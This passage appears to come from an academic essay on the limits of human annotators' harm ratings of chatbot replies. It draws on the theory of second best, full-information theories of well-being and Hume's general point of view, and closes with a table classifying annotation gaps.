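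In *The Epistemology of Second Best*, law professor Lawson (2022) argues that this is a general problem with evidence, since adding to incomplete evidence can make a judgment worse. To know whether one more fact will help, a person would need to know how her judgment improves or worsens as she learns more, how far she is from full knowledge, and whether she is likely to reach it. Lawson thinks there is often no way to learn the first of these without acquiring all the evidence.

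Lawson says that this can happen, but won't always. Someone who weighed evidence perfectly could expect to do better by learning more, even though a particular fact might mislead her. Giving annotators relevant facts is therefore still a sensible policy, but it doesn't tell us how far their verdict on a particular case remains from the ideal one, or in which direction. The same goes for attention. A forced delay changed how philosophers judged the trolley cases, but we don't know what they would say after a week.

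### Repairing one fault at a time

Fully correcting one of the annotators' shortcomings can also move their verdict further from the ideal. Suppose an ideal judge would rate a chatbot's reply about a medicine 60 out of 100 for harmfulness. The annotators don't know that the user is pregnant, which lowers their ratings by 20 points. They also worry that a checker will reject lenient ratings, which raises them by 15. Their rating is therefore 55, but if they were told about the pregnancy and still worried about the checker, it would rise to 75, which is 15 points from the ideal instead of 5.

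| Repair | Average rating | Distance from ideal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 5 |
| Remove the fear of rejection | 40 | 20 |
| Mention the pregnancy | 75 | 15 |
| Both | 60 | 0 |

Correcting only one of two biases makes the ratings worse if the biases had nearly cancelled out. When two biases point in opposite directions, removing one helps only if it is more than twice as large as the other. When they point in the same direction, removing either one helps.

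In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general result of this kind, the theory of second best. If one condition for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting the others as fully as possible is not necessarily the next best option. Their examples came from tariffs and taxes, but Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, shows that the theorem concerns optimisation in general. He also explains when it does not apply, mainly when the conditions are separable, which roughly means that the best setting for one does not depend on the others. In the medicine example the biases add up, but the total distance from the ideal is not the sum of the distances each bias would cause alone, so the value of correcting one bias depends on the other.

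Besharov (2004), in *Second‐Best Considerations in Correcting Cognitive Biases*, applies the idea to human judgment. If a friend lacks willpower, overconfidence may be what gets him to work, so curing it could hurt him. Besharov shows that when some biases are unknown, correcting all the known ones can make a decision better or worse. He adds that if nobody knows the correct decision, finding a bias does not prove that the actual decision was bad.

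Nobody seems to have tested whether annotators' biases offset each other in this way, but they might. If a dataset contained both false alarms caused by missing context and stereotypes that annotators had overlooked, supplying the context would remove some of the false alarms but leave the stereotypes unflagged, so the total number of flags could end up further from the correct number.

Known biases are still worth correcting. If biases of 20 and 15 points were equally likely to point in the same direction or in opposite ones, the typical (root-mean-square) error would be 25 points with neither corrected, 20 with the smaller one corrected and 15 with the larger one corrected. When nothing is known about the other biases, correcting one reduces error on average, but it can increase error in a particular dataset. A researcher who tested all four combinations of corrections couldn't tell whether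 this had happened, because they would see the ratings in the table above but not how far each was from the ideal judge's rating.

### Could anyone be fully informed?

The argument so far has assumed that a fully informed judge would reach some verdict. In the 1990s, three philosophers disputed a similar assumption in a theory of well-being, which holds that what is good for you is roughly what a fully informed version of yourself would want for you. Their objections also apply to a moral judge who, like Firth's, must vividly grasp what everyone's situation is like.

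Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach "unworkable". *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern's reconstruction of his argument on the forum LessWrong, describes two ways a judge could learn what different lives are like. She could live them one after another and remember them all. But a judge who remembers a hundred healthy lives would not experience five years of waiting for a kidney as Patient A did, with one life to lose and no idea how it would end. Or she could forget each life before starting the next. She would then experience each life as the person living it did, but her verdicts from different lives might contradict one another, and it is unclear how she should choose between them.

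One of two further objections Connie Rosati raised in 1995 is that a person may not care what her informed self wants. In a review of Rosati's paper, Norlin (1995) gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. An adviser would need empathy to fully understand the friends' discomfort, and the advice might not move a person who lacks empathy. As Shemmer (2011) puts Rosati's point in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, the person may feel that her informed self is "not really her". An annotator could react similarly if she learned that an all-knowing judge disagreed with her.

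Her other objection, which Sobel shares, is that the idea of full information is incoherent. To compare a sympathetic life with an obtuse one, the adviser would have to appreciate each from the inside, and nobody can hold two conflicting points of view at once. Shemmer thinks this objection succeeds against the usual version of the theory. Similarly, someone judging the remark that the Catholic Church will take decades to "wise up" would have to hear it both as a believer and as someone who finds it funny.

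Don Loeb, also writing in 1995, worried that learning enough could take many lifetimes and that the verdict might keep changing as new information arrived. Stopping at the science of the person's own day would make what is good for her depend on when she happened to live.

Defenders have several replies. Norlin argues that Rosati shows only that an ideal adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. Gwern thinks Sobel's argument assumes that the judge must never err. A judge who is merely very reliable could occasionally contradict herself. Anton Tupa, in a 2006 thesis that Gwern summarises, denies that a judge must experience a life to assess it, because knowing facts about the life may be enough. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati by counting a person's ideals about who to become among her present motives. Fumagalli (2025),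 in *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*, argues that theories based on informed preferences are more plausible than critics maintain.

The replies work best for an imperfect judge. Rosati herself allows that an informed standpoint can have authority if it addresses the concerns that made us look for one. She also describes "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Rested, well-briefed annotators could come close to these conditions.

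Hume offers another standard that people could meet. *On Why Hume's "General Point of View" Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be* (Sayre-McCord 1994) describes this standard as how a character trait usually affects the person who has it and those around them. People can work this out from where they are, whereas their guesses about what an all-knowing observer would think would probably differ as much as their own opinions do. But the people around someone may be biased or see only one side of him. Ben-Moshe therefore adds a second stage in *Hume's General Point of View*. Spectators first sympathise with people in the person's different circles, then use conversation and shared reasoning to combine what they have learned.

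A developer could try something similar by collecting accounts from people affected by a chatbot's advice and having others discuss those accounts. Researchers could then measure how far ordinary annotators fall short of that panel. But using the panel as the standard would define away part of the gap, because a prejudice shared by every well-informed person is an error by the standard of Firth's observer but might not be by the panel's.

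Another question is why anyone should idealise the judge at all. In 2005 the philosopher David Enoch compared idealising the judge with checking a watch's batteries, which makes sense only because the time does not depend on the watch. If an ideal judge's verdict *makes* an act wrong, it is not obvious why better judging conditions should matter. If the verdict tracks something independent, better conditions matter because they make it more reliable, but then even an ideal judge, though very reliable, could in principle be wrong.

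### Whose views to count

Correcting a skewed pool of annotators requires choosing a population to match. In the earlier reweighting example, where 60% of annotators under 40 and 30% of older ones approved of an act, matching the general population gave an approval rate of 43.5%. If 80% of the chatbot's users are under 40, matching the users instead gives 54%, a majority. If the question is about kidneys and 20% of the patients waiting for one are under 40, matching the patients gives 36%.

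All three calculations use the same labels, and none contains a mistake. The developer has to decide whether the tool should answer to citizens, users or the people it affects. She must also decide whether to balance religion and politics as well as age, and whether every person or every country should count equally. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk ask "whose preferences, in what state, define alignment?" The raters' state is a further choice, because the same raters might answer differently when rested than when exhausted.

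The concept of an ideal judge doesn't help much in deciding how to weight different annotators. If each case has one correct verdict, the most weight should go to whoever comes closest to it, regardless of their share of the population, but the labels can't be used to identify who that is. If ideal judges could hold different values, the weights determine how much influence each of those values gets, and the developer needs a view about fairness to set them.

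Hume's focus on the people around the person judged suggests giving more weight to the judgments of those an act affects. They often know the most about it, but they also have the largest stake in it. Transplant patients, for example, would understand five years of waiting better than most Prolific annotators, but they might need the kidney themselves.

| | Gap | How researchers can detect it | What a remedy can do |
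|---|---|---|---|
| **Measurable and repairable** | Careless clicking | Reversed questions and attention checks | Screening removes much of it |
| | Occasion noise and independent personal bias | Repeated questions and several annotators | Averaging shrinks both |
| | Missing facts that someone has recorded | Label the case with and without them | The task designer can add them |
| | Misread instructions | Compare each person's labels with the rules | Clearer instructions |
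| **Measurable but stubborn** | Effects of wording | Assign wordings at random | More time and training barely help, and there may be no neutral wording |
| | A stake in the case | Assign sides at random | Warnings improve predictions more than views of what is fair |
| | Errors common to one office or supplier | Compare offices on the same cases | More offices help, but more people in one office barely do |
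| | Demographic skew | Compare the pool with a chosen population | Reweighting works only after someone has chosen the population |
| **Not measurable from labels** | A bias that all annotators share, where no outside check exists | None | Nobody could tell whether a remedy had worked |
| | The distance to a fully informed verdict | None, because experiments show only the next few steps | More facts usually help, by an unknown amount |
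| | Which population's views should count | None, because this is a moral and political choice | People can make the choice openly and defend it |
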